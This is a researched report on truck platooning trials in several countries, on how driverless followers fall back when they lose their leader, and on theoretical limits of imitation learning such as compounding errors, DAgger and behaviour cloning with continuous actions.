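The Canadian trial ran in January 2022 with two trucks carrying commercial freight. The Alberta Motor Transport Association's *Cooperative Truck Platooning Systems Trial* (2022) records 41 trips by nine drivers, covering 23,400 km. Only 28 of the trips were meant for platooning, and the trucks were linked for 3,150 km. The system steered, accelerated and braked, but it was SAE Level 2, so the drivers had to watch the road throughout.

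Temperatures ranged from −27 °C to 12 °C. Jiang and Shahbakhti report that the trucks were linked for an average of 60.7% of the time they spent on the 234 km of highway between the two cities' outskirts. The share on individual trips ranged from 4% to 96%. The total distance of 3,150 km suggests a lower average, since it is 48% of the 6,552 km that 28 full runs over that stretch would cover.

The trial shows that the equipment works in severe cold, and Jiang and Shahbakhti call their results "conclusive evidence" that platooning is feasible in winter at time gaps of three to five seconds. But the trial provides much less evidence about snow and ice, because the safety rules prohibited platooning on icy or snow-covered roads and in falling snow, freezing rain, fog or strong wind. Of the 28 platooning trips, 20 were on bare, dry road and six on bare, wet road. One had a partly snow-covered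 road, and one had snow or ice only on the shoulder. On several other days, the drivers left the system off because of snow.

The leader's experience seems most likely to mislead the follower on slippery roads. The leader may cross a patch of ice at a steady speed without trouble, while the follower may reach the same patch while braking to restore its gap. The Norwegian drivers worried about this. When they met sleet on a mountain pass near the end of the route, the lead driver switched off his cruise control and warned that each truck would brake harder than the one in front. The second driver also took over his speed and braking, but the third left the system on. That lasted about 15 minutes. Apart from this and the two Canadian trips, the trials included almost no driving in snow.

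The Canadian follower braked more often than its leader, even on mostly dry road. While the trucks were linked, the follower slowed at 0.5 m/s² or more 147 times and the leader 71 times. At 1 m/s² or more, the counts were 37 and 16. The hardest braking, 2.02 m/s², came when a car cut in. None of this braking was violent, and the Alberta Motor Transport Association reports no near misses, but the higher counts mean that the follower regularly had to brake when the leader did not.

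The trucks were also far apart. Alberta's transport authorities required a time gap of at least three seconds, and the actual gap was usually about a second longer than the setting, so the follower was typically more than 100 metres behind. The trucks communicated over the mobile phone network, with a median delay of 0.35 to 0.71 seconds depending on the trip. At 95 km/h, a truck travels 9 to 19 metres in that time. A follower four seconds behind can tolerate this delay, but one at HelmUK's 19 metres could not rely on such a slow link in an emergency stop. The absence of near misses in Alberta is therefore weak evidence about platoons that drive close together.

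A heavy load can lengthen a truck's stopping distance, so the Canadian project required the heavier truck to lead, which sometimes meant swapping trailers. On one trip the follower was heavier despite this rule, and its driver was reluctant to switch the system on. HelmUK also put its heaviest truck in front, carrying 22.5 tonnes of cargo, followed by one carrying 9.2 tonnes and then an empty one. Its software compared the loads and would have lengthened the gap from 0.8 to 1.4 seconds if a full truck had followed an empty one.

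Even with this precaution, HelmUK could not use its planned gap of 0.5 seconds, because the manufacturer's tests showed that braking varied too much from one truck and trailer to another. The project increased the gap to 0.8 seconds, which adds about 7 metres at 53 mph.

Putting the heaviest truck first makes a crash in an emergency stop less likely, but it can make hills harder. In Norway, the light truck at the back could not keep up when the two heavy ones gathered speed on a descent. Its driver thought three equally loaded trucks would have behaved alike. He smoothed the ride by repeatedly adjusting his set speed to suit the hill he could see ahead.

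### Easier motorways

The German trial covered the greatest distance. For seven months, two linked trucks carried freight for the logistics company DB Schenker on the A9 motorway between Nuremberg and Munich. They drove about 35,000 km, 15 to 21 metres apart, according to Cullen (2019) in *Truck Platooning Pilot in Germany Deemed Runaway Success*. The drivers had to intervene once every 2,000 km, "much less than expected", and the system ran smoothly 98% of the time. The trucks used 3% to 4% less fuel.

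These figures come from the project's partners, including the truck's manufacturer, MAN. They are plausible for a motorway, but they don't show what counted as an intervention or what happened in the other 2% of the time. At one intervention per 2,000 km, the trial would have had 17 or 18 in all, and the cause of each would be more useful to know than the average.

On the Norwegian route, the second driver acted about once a minute, or roughly once per kilometre, and the third about once every two minutes, or roughly once every two kilometres. Log and colleagues counted hand actions as well as pedal presses, and some were as minor as changing a setting. The German partners almost certainly used a narrower definition, so the difference in counts does not show that the rural road was a thousand times harder. Still, a follower's record on a motorway is a poor predictor of how much help it would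 need on a mountain road.

The Dutch trial was smaller but better documented. On 20 days between June and September 2022, two trucks loaded with concrete blocks drove between Venlo and the port of Rotterdam, each covering about 5,300 km. Hogema and colleagues divided the trips between human driving, adaptive cruise control and radio-linked adaptive cruise control. On the radio-linked trips, which totalled about 2,200 km, the rear truck used a time gap of 1.0 or 1.5 seconds.

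Four specially trained drivers took part, and an operator sat beside the driver of the rear truck. During each drive, the two drivers and the operator discussed the surrounding traffic over a shared voice channel. They drove only in daylight on working days, avoided heavy rain, snow, dense fog and strong wind, and switched off the radio-linked control before every tunnel. They did not platoon near accidents or roadworks. If a vehicle looked likely to merge, they were supposed to widen the gap by hand.

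Under these conditions, the trial had no safety problems or near incidents. This is limited evidence of safety, because the rules kept the platoon out of most of the situations that caused trouble elsewhere. Both automatic systems kept a steadier speed and gap than the human drivers did, which is a real advantage. But the radio-linked truck varied its speed enough to raise its energy use, which Hogema and colleagues attribute to a controller optimised for performance and for safety in case of a fault.

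The Interstate 70 project in Ohio and Indiana set out to test automated trucks in the Midwest's bad weather. According to AASHTO Journal's *Ohio DOT, Indiana DOT Help Test Autonomous Trucks*, the two states' transport departments considered this "crucial" because most automated vehicles had been tested in warmer and more predictable climates. The multi-year project costs $8.8 million and is partly funded by the US Department of Transportation. The trucks haul freight for EASE Logistics as part of its ordinary business. A purple light on the cab shows police when the trucks are linked.

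The I-70 follower steers itself for parts of the trip, so this trial also tests how well a follower copies the leader's steering. In the British, Norwegian and Dutch trials, a person steered the follower and would have corrected it if it had drifted half a metre from the leader's path. Both I-70 trucks also have drivers, so, as with Kratos's trip to San Diego, the number of times the drivers took over matters more than the distance.

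### How much the distances can prove

The five completed trials differed widely in what they asked of the follower:

| Trial | Distance | Gap | Roads and weather | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Over 12,000 miles (19,300 km), including days without platooning | 0.8 s | Motorway; split up before 54 of 60 junctions | National Highways |
| Norway | 380 km | About 2–3 s | Rural road with sharp bends, steep hills and tunnels; mostly dry | Log and colleagues |
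| Canada | 3,150 km linked | 3–5 s as set, about 1 s longer in practice | Mostly straight highway; no platooning on ice or snow-covered road | Alberta Motor Transport Association |
| Germany | About 35,000 km | 15–21 m | One motorway | Cullen |
| Netherlands | About 5,300 km per truck, 2,200 km of it on radio-linked trips | 1.0–1.5 s with radio | Motorway; daylight and good weather | Hogema and colleagues |

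Such distances are too short to measure how often crashes happen, because crashes are rare. As a rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in n kilometres, one can be about 95% confident that it happens no more often than three times in n kilometres. The five trials add up to about 60,000 km, counting every HelmUK mile but only the linked or radio-linked distance in Canada and the Netherlands. Even if none of them had a crash, this would rule out only crash rates above one per 20,000 km, which is five crashes a year for a truck that drives 100,000 km a year.

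This calculation overstates the evidence from the trials because it treats five different systems as one and counts HelmUK miles on which the trucks were not linked. On HelmUK's platooning days, the trucks were linked for only 36.8% of the driving time. HelmUK's instruments recorded fuel use continuously, but halfway through the project the researchers calculated that they would need thousands of journeys to establish the small difference in fuel use with 95% confidence. Establishing a difference in crash rates would take far more driving.

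Researchers therefore rely on substitutes such as hard braking and short time gaps, which occur often enough to count. These mostly measure how well the follower keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, which is what a gap controller is built to do. They are less useful for detecting danger to a driver on a slip road who cannot find a space. National Highways acknowledges that risks remain at junctions and during lane changes, although its substitute measures do not clearly show them.

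The choice of route also limits what can be concluded from the results. HelmUK's motorways had typical junction spacing for England, averaging 5.59 km against 5.56 km nationally, but the platoon avoided nine in ten of those junctions. The Canadian highway was mostly straight with gentle slopes. Norway's route was the only one researchers chose because it was difficult, and the trial there found more faults in 380 km than the German partners reported in 35,000 km. A short trial on a difficult road can be the better test for finding out how following fails. Estimating how often it fails in ordinary use requires a route with ordinary conditions, including bad weather and awkward junctions.

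Safety drivers make the results harder to interpret, because they step in before anyone can see what the machine would have done. The Norwegian drivers covered the brake in bends, and the Dutch drivers were ready to make room for merging cars. HelmUK's drivers had to respond to vehicles that cut in, after track tests showed that the system did not reliably detect motorcycles. These precautions were sensible, but they mean that a clean record may be partly due to the drivers. The German trial had one intervention per 2,000 km, which would be 50 a year for a truck that drives 100,000 km. Drivers may have made some of these interventions out of caution when the follower would have driven safely without them. Without an account of each intervention, the trial cannot show how many of the 50 would have ended in a crash with nobody in the cab.

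## What a follower does when it can no longer follow

On 22 February 2021, three large trucks drove along about 15 km of Japan's Shin-Tomei Expressway at 80 km/h, about 9 metres apart, and only the first had anyone at the wheel. An experienced safety officer sat in the passenger seat of each following truck, according to the transport ministry (MLIT)'s announcement, *高速道路におけるトラックの後続車無人隊列走行技術を実現しました* (2021). In the European and Canadian trials, a driver in the following truck could take over when it lost its leader, but the Japanese trucks needed a fallback they could carry out by themselves.

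The trading company Toyota Tsusho ran the project for the transport and economy ministries. Its final report, *令和2年度「高度な自動走行・MaaS等の社会実装に向けた研究開発・実証事業」* (2021), calls the method "electronic towing", in which the lead truck pulls the others as a tractor pulls a trailer, but by radio and sensors.

### Finding the leader's path

On the open road, each follower measured its distance and sideways offset from the truck ahead with three laser scanners and a stereo camera. If one set of sensors failed or lost the truck ahead, the computer switched to the next. In the tight bends of service areas, neither the scanners nor the camera could keep the truck ahead in view, so the lead truck sent its satellite positions by radio, and the follower's computer joined them into a path and steered along it.

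Satellite reception in the service areas failed more often than the engineers had expected, so they buried magnets in the road as a backup. Sensors under the front and rear of each truck had to pass over the magnets, which the lead driver could not see from the cab. A row of lights in the driver's line of sight showed how far off the truck was. Even with this help, drivers missed magnets in sharp bends because they could not steer as precisely as the followers needed. Toyota Tsusho recommends that future lead trucks steer themselves wherever there are magnets.

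On the main carriageway, the largest sideways error in 31 runs with the final software was 0.34 metres. The trucks are 2.5 metres wide and the lane is 3.7 metres, which leaves 0.6 metres on each side. If the lead driver strays 0.25 metres from the centre, a follower has 0.35 metres left, so even with the largest error it would have stayed in its lane by one centimetre. Typical errors were much smaller, averaging less than 0.1 metres on the day of the driverless run.

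The lead driver was in charge of a platoon about 60 metres long. Screens in the cab replaced mirrors and showed the road beside and behind the platoon, and radar at the back of the trucks triggered a warning if a lane change looked dangerous. Another display used colour and words to show which truck or sensor had a fault and whether a fallback had started. Whether one person can drive and supervise two more trucks this way is a separate problem.

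### Slow down, pull over or stop

The engineers duplicated or triplicated the computers, brakes, steering motors, radio links and sensors, so that one fault would not leave a truck helpless. The response depended on how much backup remained:

| What happens | What the platoon does |
|---|---|
| One of the three radio links fails | Slows to 50 km/h and keeps following |
| Two radio links fail, or one brake system | The lead driver takes all three trucks to the shoulder |
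| All three radio links fail, or two brake systems | The followers brake and stop by themselves |
| A vehicle cuts in and leaves enough room | Slows down until the vehicle leaves |
| A vehicle cuts in and leaves too little room | The followers brake and stop by themselves |

A platoon that has slowed down can return to normal if the fault clears, but followers that have begun an emergency stop cannot resume. Toyota Tsusho's outline for a publicity video gives a simpler rule, that any cut-in ends in a stop. At motorway speed the two rules probably have the same result, because a car 4.5 metres long in a 9-metre gap leaves little more than 2 metres at each end.

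The followers brake at 0.2 g, about 2 m/s², which is gentle for an emergency. The engineers chose this rate to give drivers behind time to react. From 80 km/h, a stop takes about 11 seconds and 126 metres. The truck has to steer itself throughout. On a test track, the followers stayed in their lane even when the stop began while the leader was changing lanes.

Once it has stopped, the truck is standing on a motorway. Any driver who comes up behind at full speed has to notice that it is not moving, and someone has to come and fetch it. Toyota Tsusho lists this rescue as an unsolved problem. The project could not have the truck pull onto the shoulder by itself, because it would then be driving automatically, which the rules for electronic towing do not cover. The lead driver can take the whole platoon to the shoulder as long as the link works, but after the most serious faults, when the followers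 most need to leave the road, they have to stop where they are.

The engineers disabled the emergency stop during the earlier expressway runs, when drivers still sat in the followers, because a needless stop could be dangerous. The system only displayed a message when it would have stopped. The platoon did slow down several times on the expressway because of partial faults or growing errors in position, but it recovered each time.

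Both fallbacks were active on 22 February, but neither was needed. The trucks made two round trips, about 60 km in all, in clear weather. Another vehicle had checked the route half an hour earlier, two motorway patrol cars drove behind the platoon, and an observer at the route's only interchange reported by radio which vehicles were about to join. The run shows that the followers could track the leader with nobody at the wheel, which they had already done on a test track with nobody aboard at all. It provides hardly any evidence about the fallbacks, because they were tested only on the track. There, engineers deliberately switched off computers, brakes, radios and sensors, and the trucks stopped as intended, with no ordinary traffic behind them.

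### A gap too short to enter

A cut-in could leave two trucks stopped on a motorway, so the project tried hard to prevent cut-ins. The final evaluation by the economy ministry (METI), *高度な自動走行・MaaS等の社会実装に向けた研究開発・実証事業 技術評価報告書（終了時評価）* (2021), gives preventing cut-ins as the reason for the project's target gap between trucks of 10 metres or less at 80 km/h. The trucks also carried large warnings on their sides that cutting in was dangerous.

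The project's own figures suggest that the short gap deterred cut-ins. In a parallel trial, trucks from four manufacturers drove in platoons with a driver in every cab and gaps of about 35 metres. Over roughly 5,400 km, other vehicles cut in 222 times, or once every 24 km. The platoons with the short gap covered about 41,000 km between 2018 and 2020. Toyota Tsusho, which counted cut-ins and attempted cut-ins as near misses, recorded 17 near misses in total, or one every 2,400 km.

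The real effect is probably smaller than this hundredfold difference. The first figure counts every cut-in, and the second counts only incidents that someone judged to be near misses. The roads also differed, and the drivers sometimes split up the short-gap platoon before a risky junction. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the figures. Pedestrians behaved similarly. In 2018, people in service areas walked up to the 10-metre gaps between slowly moving trucks. Nobody did so after the project cut the gap there to 5 metres, although staff were also directing traffic by then.

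Most of the remaining near misses happened where roadworks closed a lane and traffic had to merge. A driver whose lane is ending may have to move into the next lane even if the gap is short. The rate fell sharply in the last year, after workers had finished widening much of the road to three lanes.

A short gap makes the followers depend on the radio link. A longer gap would make losing the link less dangerous but would make it more likely that another vehicle cuts in, so no single distance protects against both.

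### Japan's turn to trucks that drive themselves

Toyota Tsusho makes a good case for following. A Level 4 truck, which drives itself, needs digital maps and highly reliable perception and judgement. The company's project did without most of these by having trucks with nobody at the wheel follow a human-driven truck through ordinary traffic at 80 km/h.

The same report lists the unsolved problems: roadworks, merging traffic, heavy rain, snow and fog, broken-down vehicles that force a lane change, and the rescue of followers that have stopped. There were also commercial obstacles. Three trucks in a straight line take up a lot of room in a crowded service area, and the lead driver needed a towing licence.

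The outside experts who reviewed the project for the economy ministry judged that it had met its technical goals but was still some way from commercial use. One called the business model unclear. Another pointed out that developers abroad had found smaller fuel savings than they had hoped, and that some were moving straight to automated trucks without platooning first.

The ministries had planned to commercialise driverless following from fiscal 2022, but in April 2021 they set out a new five-year programme for Level 4 instead. They explained in MLIT's *令和２年度自動走行ビジネス検討会報告書「自動走行の実現及び普及に向けた取組報告と方針 Version5.0」を取りまとめました* (2021) that the results so far would remain limited in technology, services and area. This explanation is too general to show how much the fallback problem mattered. The government's growth strategy also already included Level 4 trucks from fiscal 2025, so the ministries were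 partly moving on to the next item.

The new programme removed the restriction that had kept the followers in their lane. Toyota Tsusho's *令和3年度「無人自動運転等の先進MaaS実装加速化推進事業」* (2022), the first report on the successor project, assumes trucks that can change lanes to get around an obstacle or to reach the shoulder after a fault. Most of the 15 haulage companies interviewed for the project would rather have a truck keep going if at all possible than stop automatically whenever it meets a traffic jam, an object on the road or sudden bad weather. They worried about late deliveries and about who would collect the truck. Customers may therefore not accept a fallback that happens often, even if engineers regard it as safe.

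In the presentation *自動運転トラックの社会実装に向けた現状と課題*, 錫村 (Suzumura, 2023), one of the project's leaders, gives a timetable of Level 4 trucks on expressways from fiscal 2025 and practical use from fiscal 2026. The four main Japanese truck makers announced in November 2024 that road tests had begun on the Shin-Tomei expressway (Youd, 2024, *Japanese truck-makers launch L4 autonomous trials*). In 2026 the programme has reached the period its planners set for practical use, but the start of road tests does not show that the trucks can work on the expressway without a person aboard.

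### When the leader leaves

Another vehicle can cut in between the follower and its leader. The leader can also drive away and leave the follower facing whatever the leader just avoided.

In January 2018, a Tesla Model S was following another vehicle at about 21 mph on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. Its Autopilot system was steering and controlling the speed, with the cruising speed set to 80 mph by the driver. A fire truck stood across the lane ahead while its crew dealt with an earlier accident. Three or four seconds before the crash, the vehicle in front of the Tesla changed lanes. With no leader to limit its speed, the Tesla accelerated towards its set speed and hit the fire truck at about 31 mph. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash, the collision warning sounded about half a second before impact and the automatic emergency brake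 did not act. Nobody was hurt. The board blamed the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system, and also Autopilot's design, which allowed him to stop paying attention.

Unlike a platoon follower, Autopilot follows whatever vehicle is in front, without a radio link or the other driver's knowledge. But Autopilot and the Norwegian trucks that lost sight of their leader in sharp bends both mistook the absence of a leader for a clear road. The road in Norway usually was clear as far as the truck ahead, but the leader in Culver City had moved over when the lane was blocked, so its departure should have been a reason to slow down.

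The speeds in the board's report imply that the Tesla was roughly 40 metres from the fire truck when its leader moved away. At 21 mph, the Japanese followers' gentle emergency stop would have taken about 22 metres, so even a crude rule to brake when the leader disappears would have prevented this crash.

That rule would be unworkable in ordinary traffic, though, where vehicles change lanes all the time and the lane they leave is usually empty. A car that braked to a halt each time would soon be hit from behind. To avoid stopping unnecessarily, it has to tell an empty lane from a blocked one without the leader's help.

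A United Nations regulation adopted in 2020 has since made this manoeuvre a standard test for cars that keep their lane without constant supervision. The car must avoid a stationary vehicle that comes into view when the one ahead swerves around it. Mercedes-Benz obtained approval under the regulation in December 2021 for a system that works at up to 60 km/h. So a production car can handle the Culver City situation at the speeds involved there. However, an approval test consists of a limited number of runs on a track, so it is weak evidence of how often such a car would fail in traffic, or of what a loaded truck could do at 80 km/h.

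### How much a follower must be able to do alone

These cases suggest that a follower without a safety driver needs some ability to drive by itself. Sooner or later it will lose its leader because of a cut-in, a bend, a radio failure or a lane change, and it must then choose its own actions while moving at 80 km/h. Even the simplest Japanese fallback required a truck to steer and brake on its own for 126 metres. The Japanese followers were engineered, but a learned follower would need the same ability.

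Taken further, this argument could undermine the case for following at all. A truck that can judge whether the next lane is free, cross it and stop on the shoulder already has much of what a Level 4 truck needs. A company that has to build all that may see little reason to pay for a lead driver as well. The Japanese programme moved roughly in this direction.

But a follower may need much less than that, because it only has to get through the few seconds after it loses its leader, whereas a Level 4 truck has to cope with everything it meets over hundreds of kilometres. In the last year of the Japanese trial there were 0.15 near misses per 1,000 km, or about 15 a year for a platoon that drives 100,000 km annually. If every near miss led to an emergency stop and one stop in a thousand went wrong, a platoon would have a failed stop about once in 67 years. A fallback can therefore be much less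 reliable than a complete automated driver and still cause few accidents, provided that the follower rarely needs it. But a thousand platoons would have 15 failed stops a year, so the fallback could not be very unreliable.

How good a follower's fallback has to be also depends on the road. On a private haul road, or in a lane closed to other traffic, a truck can stop where it is and block the way while endangering hardly anyone. Toyota Tsusho suggests using its technology for snowploughs and for buses in their own lanes, where stopping may well be enough. On an open motorway, stopping in place is safe only if every approaching driver notices the truck in time. There, a follower with no one aboard should at least be able to reach the shoulder by itself, and should never speed up just because its leader has gone.

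## How small copying errors add up in learned followers

A follower can stay in contact with its leader for a whole journey and still end up off the leader's path. Platoon controllers measure the gap and use it to correct small errors, but a learned follower may not measure the gap, or may not have learned how to respond to the measurement.

### Copying commands and tracking position

Suppose that a truck receives its leader's steering by radio and repeats it, but always points 0.1° to the left of where the leader pointed. At 80 km/h it moves sideways at

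22.2 m/s × sin 0.1° = 0.039 m/s

and is half a metre from the leader's path after about 13 seconds. On Japan's Shin-Tomei Expressway, where a truck in mid-lane has 0.6 metres to spare on each side, it would cross the lane marking two or three seconds later.

An error in the angle of the front wheels does more harm, because the truck keeps turning and its heading error grows too. The offset then grows with the square of the time. A truck with 6 metres between its axles would be half a metre off in less than 3 seconds.

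Suppose the first truck also has a sensor for its sideways offset, and turns 1° back towards the path for every metre of offset. The 0.1° fault is still there, but the truck settles 10 centimetres to the left of the path, where the correction cancels the fault. The Japanese followers kept to their lane on the open road by measuring their offset in this way.

Robot designers face the same choice, because a program can tell a robot arm either how hard to push or where to go. If it sends positions, a fast controller in the arm compares the actual position with the commanded one and removes the difference. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, point out that this makes the arm stable, in that one slightly wrong command shifts it a little and the effect then dies away. Kratos's electronic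 breadcrumbs have a similar advantage. Each contains a position, so a truck that misses one by 20 centimetres can still aim for the next.

A policy learned by behaviour cloning is between the two. It observes its surroundings at every step, so in principle it can correct an offset, but the recordings it learned from may contain few corrections.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the time

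Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, limit how much worse an imitator can do than its demonstrator. If a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the imitator chooses a different action in a fraction ε of the situations the demonstrator met, then the imitator's total penalty is at most T²ε higher than the demonstrator's.

The reasoning is short. Until its first mistake, the imitator has done just what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in the kind of situation the test covered. The chance that it makes a mistake somewhere in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After the first mistake, the test is no guide to its behaviour. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1, which adds up to at most T:

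extra cost ≤ (chance of a mistake) × (worst cost after it) ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

Take an imitator with ε = 0.01 and a task of T = 100 steps, such as steering ten times a second for ten seconds. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the imitator would take one wrong step on average. Suppose instead that it never recovers, so that every step after the first mistake is wrong too. Step t is then right only if all the steps up to and including it are right, which has a probability of 0.99 to the power t. The average number of wrong steps is

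(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

More than a third of the runs contain no mistakes and the rest average 59 wrong steps, so someone who watched only one run would have a fair chance of seeing no mistakes.

| Error rate ε | Steps T | Wrong steps if errors are independent | Wrong steps with no recovery | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 2 | 114 | 400 |
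| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

At the lower error rate, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps, as the square in the bound suggests. At the higher rate it only triples them, because so many of the shorter runs have already failed. (A bound of 400 on a task of 200 steps is no help, of course.)

No tighter bound holds for all tasks. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite an example in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. With ε = 0.01 and 100 items, their formula gives about 29 mistakes. That is fewer than 37 because in this example a second mistake can undo the first.

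Most driving mistakes can be corrected, though, as when a truck drifts 10 centimetres and then steers back. Ross and colleagues consider what would happen if the imitator took one wrong action and the demonstrator then took over for the rest of the task. Let u be the most that this one action could add to the total cost. If the demonstrator can always get back to normal within a few steps, a property called recoverability, u is a small number that does not depend on T. A slight steering error on a wide, empty road is recoverable, but driving off a bridge is not, and u may then be as large as T.

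With recoverability, the limit on the extra cost falls to

extra cost ≤ u × T × ε

so it grows in proportion to T and not to its square. With u = 5, the earlier example gives 5 where the old bound gave 100. The proof starts with a run in which the demonstrator does everything, then hands the imitator the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each extra step adds at most u times the chance that the imitator gets that step wrong, and there are T such additions.

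In this second bound, however, ε is the error rate in the situations the imitator gets into, not in the recorded ones. Recoverability concerns the demonstrator's skill, which the imitator may not have. For example, an experienced driver can steer out of a skid, but a policy cloned from that driver's recordings cannot be expected to do so if the recordings contain no skids. An error rate of 1% on those recordings is hardly any evidence of what the policy would do in a skid.

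### Training on the imitator's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues designed a training method to lower the error rate in the imitator's own situations. They called it DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works in rounds:

1. The demonstrator does the task. The program records the situations and actions, and trains a first policy on them.
2. The policy does the task, mistakes included, while the program records the situations it gets into.
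3. The demonstrator labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken there.
4. The program adds the new examples to all the old ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the program keeps whichever policy does best in a separate test.

In the early rounds, the demonstrator can also take some of the actions. Otherwise a nearly untrained policy spends most of its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

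After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of no more than uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate that the best single policy could have achieved on all the situations collected. DAgger alone cannot make ε small. If no policy the program can represent imitates the demonstrator well both in the middle of the road and at its edge, ε stays large however many rounds there are.

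The clearest test used a racing game in which a person steered a kart along a track floating in space. The imitator received a picture shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels and chose a steering angle five times a second. When it trained only on the person's own driving, it kept falling off the track, and more laps did not help because they were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovery. With DAgger, the imitator almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled pictures, so 15 rounds come to about 50 minutes of driving.

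A second test used the game *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the demonstrator. The demonstrator always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy sometimes ran into one and got stuck, because it had no examples of what to do when standing against a wall. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, but they then received labels for that situation and learned to get out. Even so, the best of them averaged about 3,030 units of distance on stages roughly 4,250 units long, so it still failed often.

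Step 2 is more dangerous for a truck than for a kart, which is put back in the middle of the track when it falls off. In this step a half-trained policy drives into the situations it handles worst, so on a road it needs either a simulator or a safety driver who is quick to take over. The step also takes a lot of the demonstrator's time, because every situation needs a label. Imitators that request labels only for selected situations reduce that time.

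### When recordings are enough

For more than a decade, many researchers distrusted learning from recordings alone because Ross and Bagnell's bound grows with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that, under certain conditions, the extra penalty from learning this way grows only in proportion to the task's length. If the total penalty in a run also has a ceiling that does not depend on its length, the extra penalty under those conditions need not grow at all.

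The method trains the policy with the log loss, the usual objective for language models. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrator's actual action. Over a run, these penalties sum to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole series of actions, so the log loss in effect scores complete runs.

A simplified case shows why this helps. Suppose that a program has a million candidate policies, that one of them is exactly the demonstrator's, and that it picks one that matches the demonstrator at every step of 1,000 recorded runs. A candidate that would deviate somewhere in 5% of runs is very unlikely to match all 1,000. Allowing for the million candidates, one can be 95% confident that the chosen policy deviates in at most 1.7% of new runs:

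(ln 1,000,000 + ln 20) / 1,000 ≈ 0.017

This calculation does not depend on the number of steps. The average extra cost is therefore at most 1.7 on a task of 100 steps and at most 17 on a task of 1,000 steps. If all that matters is whether a run succeeds, the figure is 1.7% for both tasks.

Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct, but it describes what happens if the error rate per step stays the same as the task gets longer. In the simplified case the rate falls, because longer recordings also contain more steps to learn from. If 1.7% of runs contain one mistake each, then ε = 0.017/T and T²ε = 0.017 × T, which is the same straight-line growth.

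This result holds only if one of the available policies matches the demonstrator exactly, the same policy is used at every step, and the actions are of a kind that an imitator can match exactly, like words or chess moves. Robots often fail the first condition because their sensors and joints differ from a person's. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that the imitator will then inevitably make some mistakes, and has to try things out in its environment to learn which mistakes to avoid.

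Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, a demonstrator who answers questions during training cannot improve on the log loss in the worst case. The kart improved a lot with extra labels but not at all with extra laps, which does not contradict the theorem because the kart test fell outside its conditions. The kart's policy was a weighted sum of pixel colours, which almost certainly could not reproduce a person's steering, and it chose from a continuous range of angles. Most learned vehicles would probably fall outside the conditions too.

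### Steering angles and other continuous actions

If a driver turns the wheel 2.00° and the imitator turns it 2.01°, the imitator has taken a different action, and it will do so at practically every step. Ross and Bagnell count every such mismatch as an error, so ε is close to 1 and their bound is about T². That bound is useless because the total loss over T steps cannot exceed T. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that more data doesn't solve the problem. After n perfect examples of a well-behaved steering rule, an imitator can be within about 1/n of the right angle and still be certain not to match it exactly.

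For continuous actions, what matters is how far off each action is and whether small errors stay small. They can grow even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues proved this by constructing systems that are stable both when left alone and when the demonstrator is in control, but in which a smooth, deterministic imitator can end up with an error of at least about 1.05 to the power T times its error on the recordings, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. That factor is about 131 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

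The proof centers on two systems that look the same in the recordings. Each has two quantities, p and q. In the recordings p is always zero, so they show how the demonstrator responds to q but not to p. The demonstrator's response to q cancels q's influence on p. In the first system, that influence also keeps p under control when nobody acts. An imitator that copies the visible response therefore removes this natural control and has to replace it with a response to p that it has never seen.

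Call the strength of that response a. With one choice of the constants, p changes at each step like this:

first system: next p = (1.5 + a) × p

second system: next p = (−0.875 + a) × p

An error in p shrinks only if the number in brackets lies between −1 and 1. This requires a to be between −2.5 and −0.5 in the first system, and between −0.125 and 1.875 in the second. No value works for both, and the imitator, unlike the demonstrator, cannot tell which system it is in. The best compromise multiplies the error by 1.19 at every step, so an error of 1 millimetre becomes 31 millimetres after 20 steps. The imitator is a little like a driver reversing without knowing whether the vehicle has a trailer, because the correction that works in one case makes things worse in the other.

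In simulations of one of these systems, the learned policies' error on recorded data fell as training continued, but they performed worse in actual use. A company that judged such an imitator only by its accuracy on recordings would think it was improving. Random actions did better in the long run than any of the learned policies, because they let the system's own stability damp the errors.

If the system is unstable without the demonstrator, as a robot that has to balance would be, the error can in the worst case double at every step until it reaches a ceiling. Ten doublings would turn an error of one millimetre into about a metre. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method of learning from recordings alone avoids this doubling in every such system.

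These are worst cases in systems that the researchers built to be difficult, and they do not show that a typical learned truck would behave this way. The proofs also allow for ways to reduce the error. An imitator that knows how the system responds can rule out policies that would destabilise it. Recordings with enough natural variation also help, because p would then not always be zero, and the upper limit on the error of plain behaviour cloning would grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

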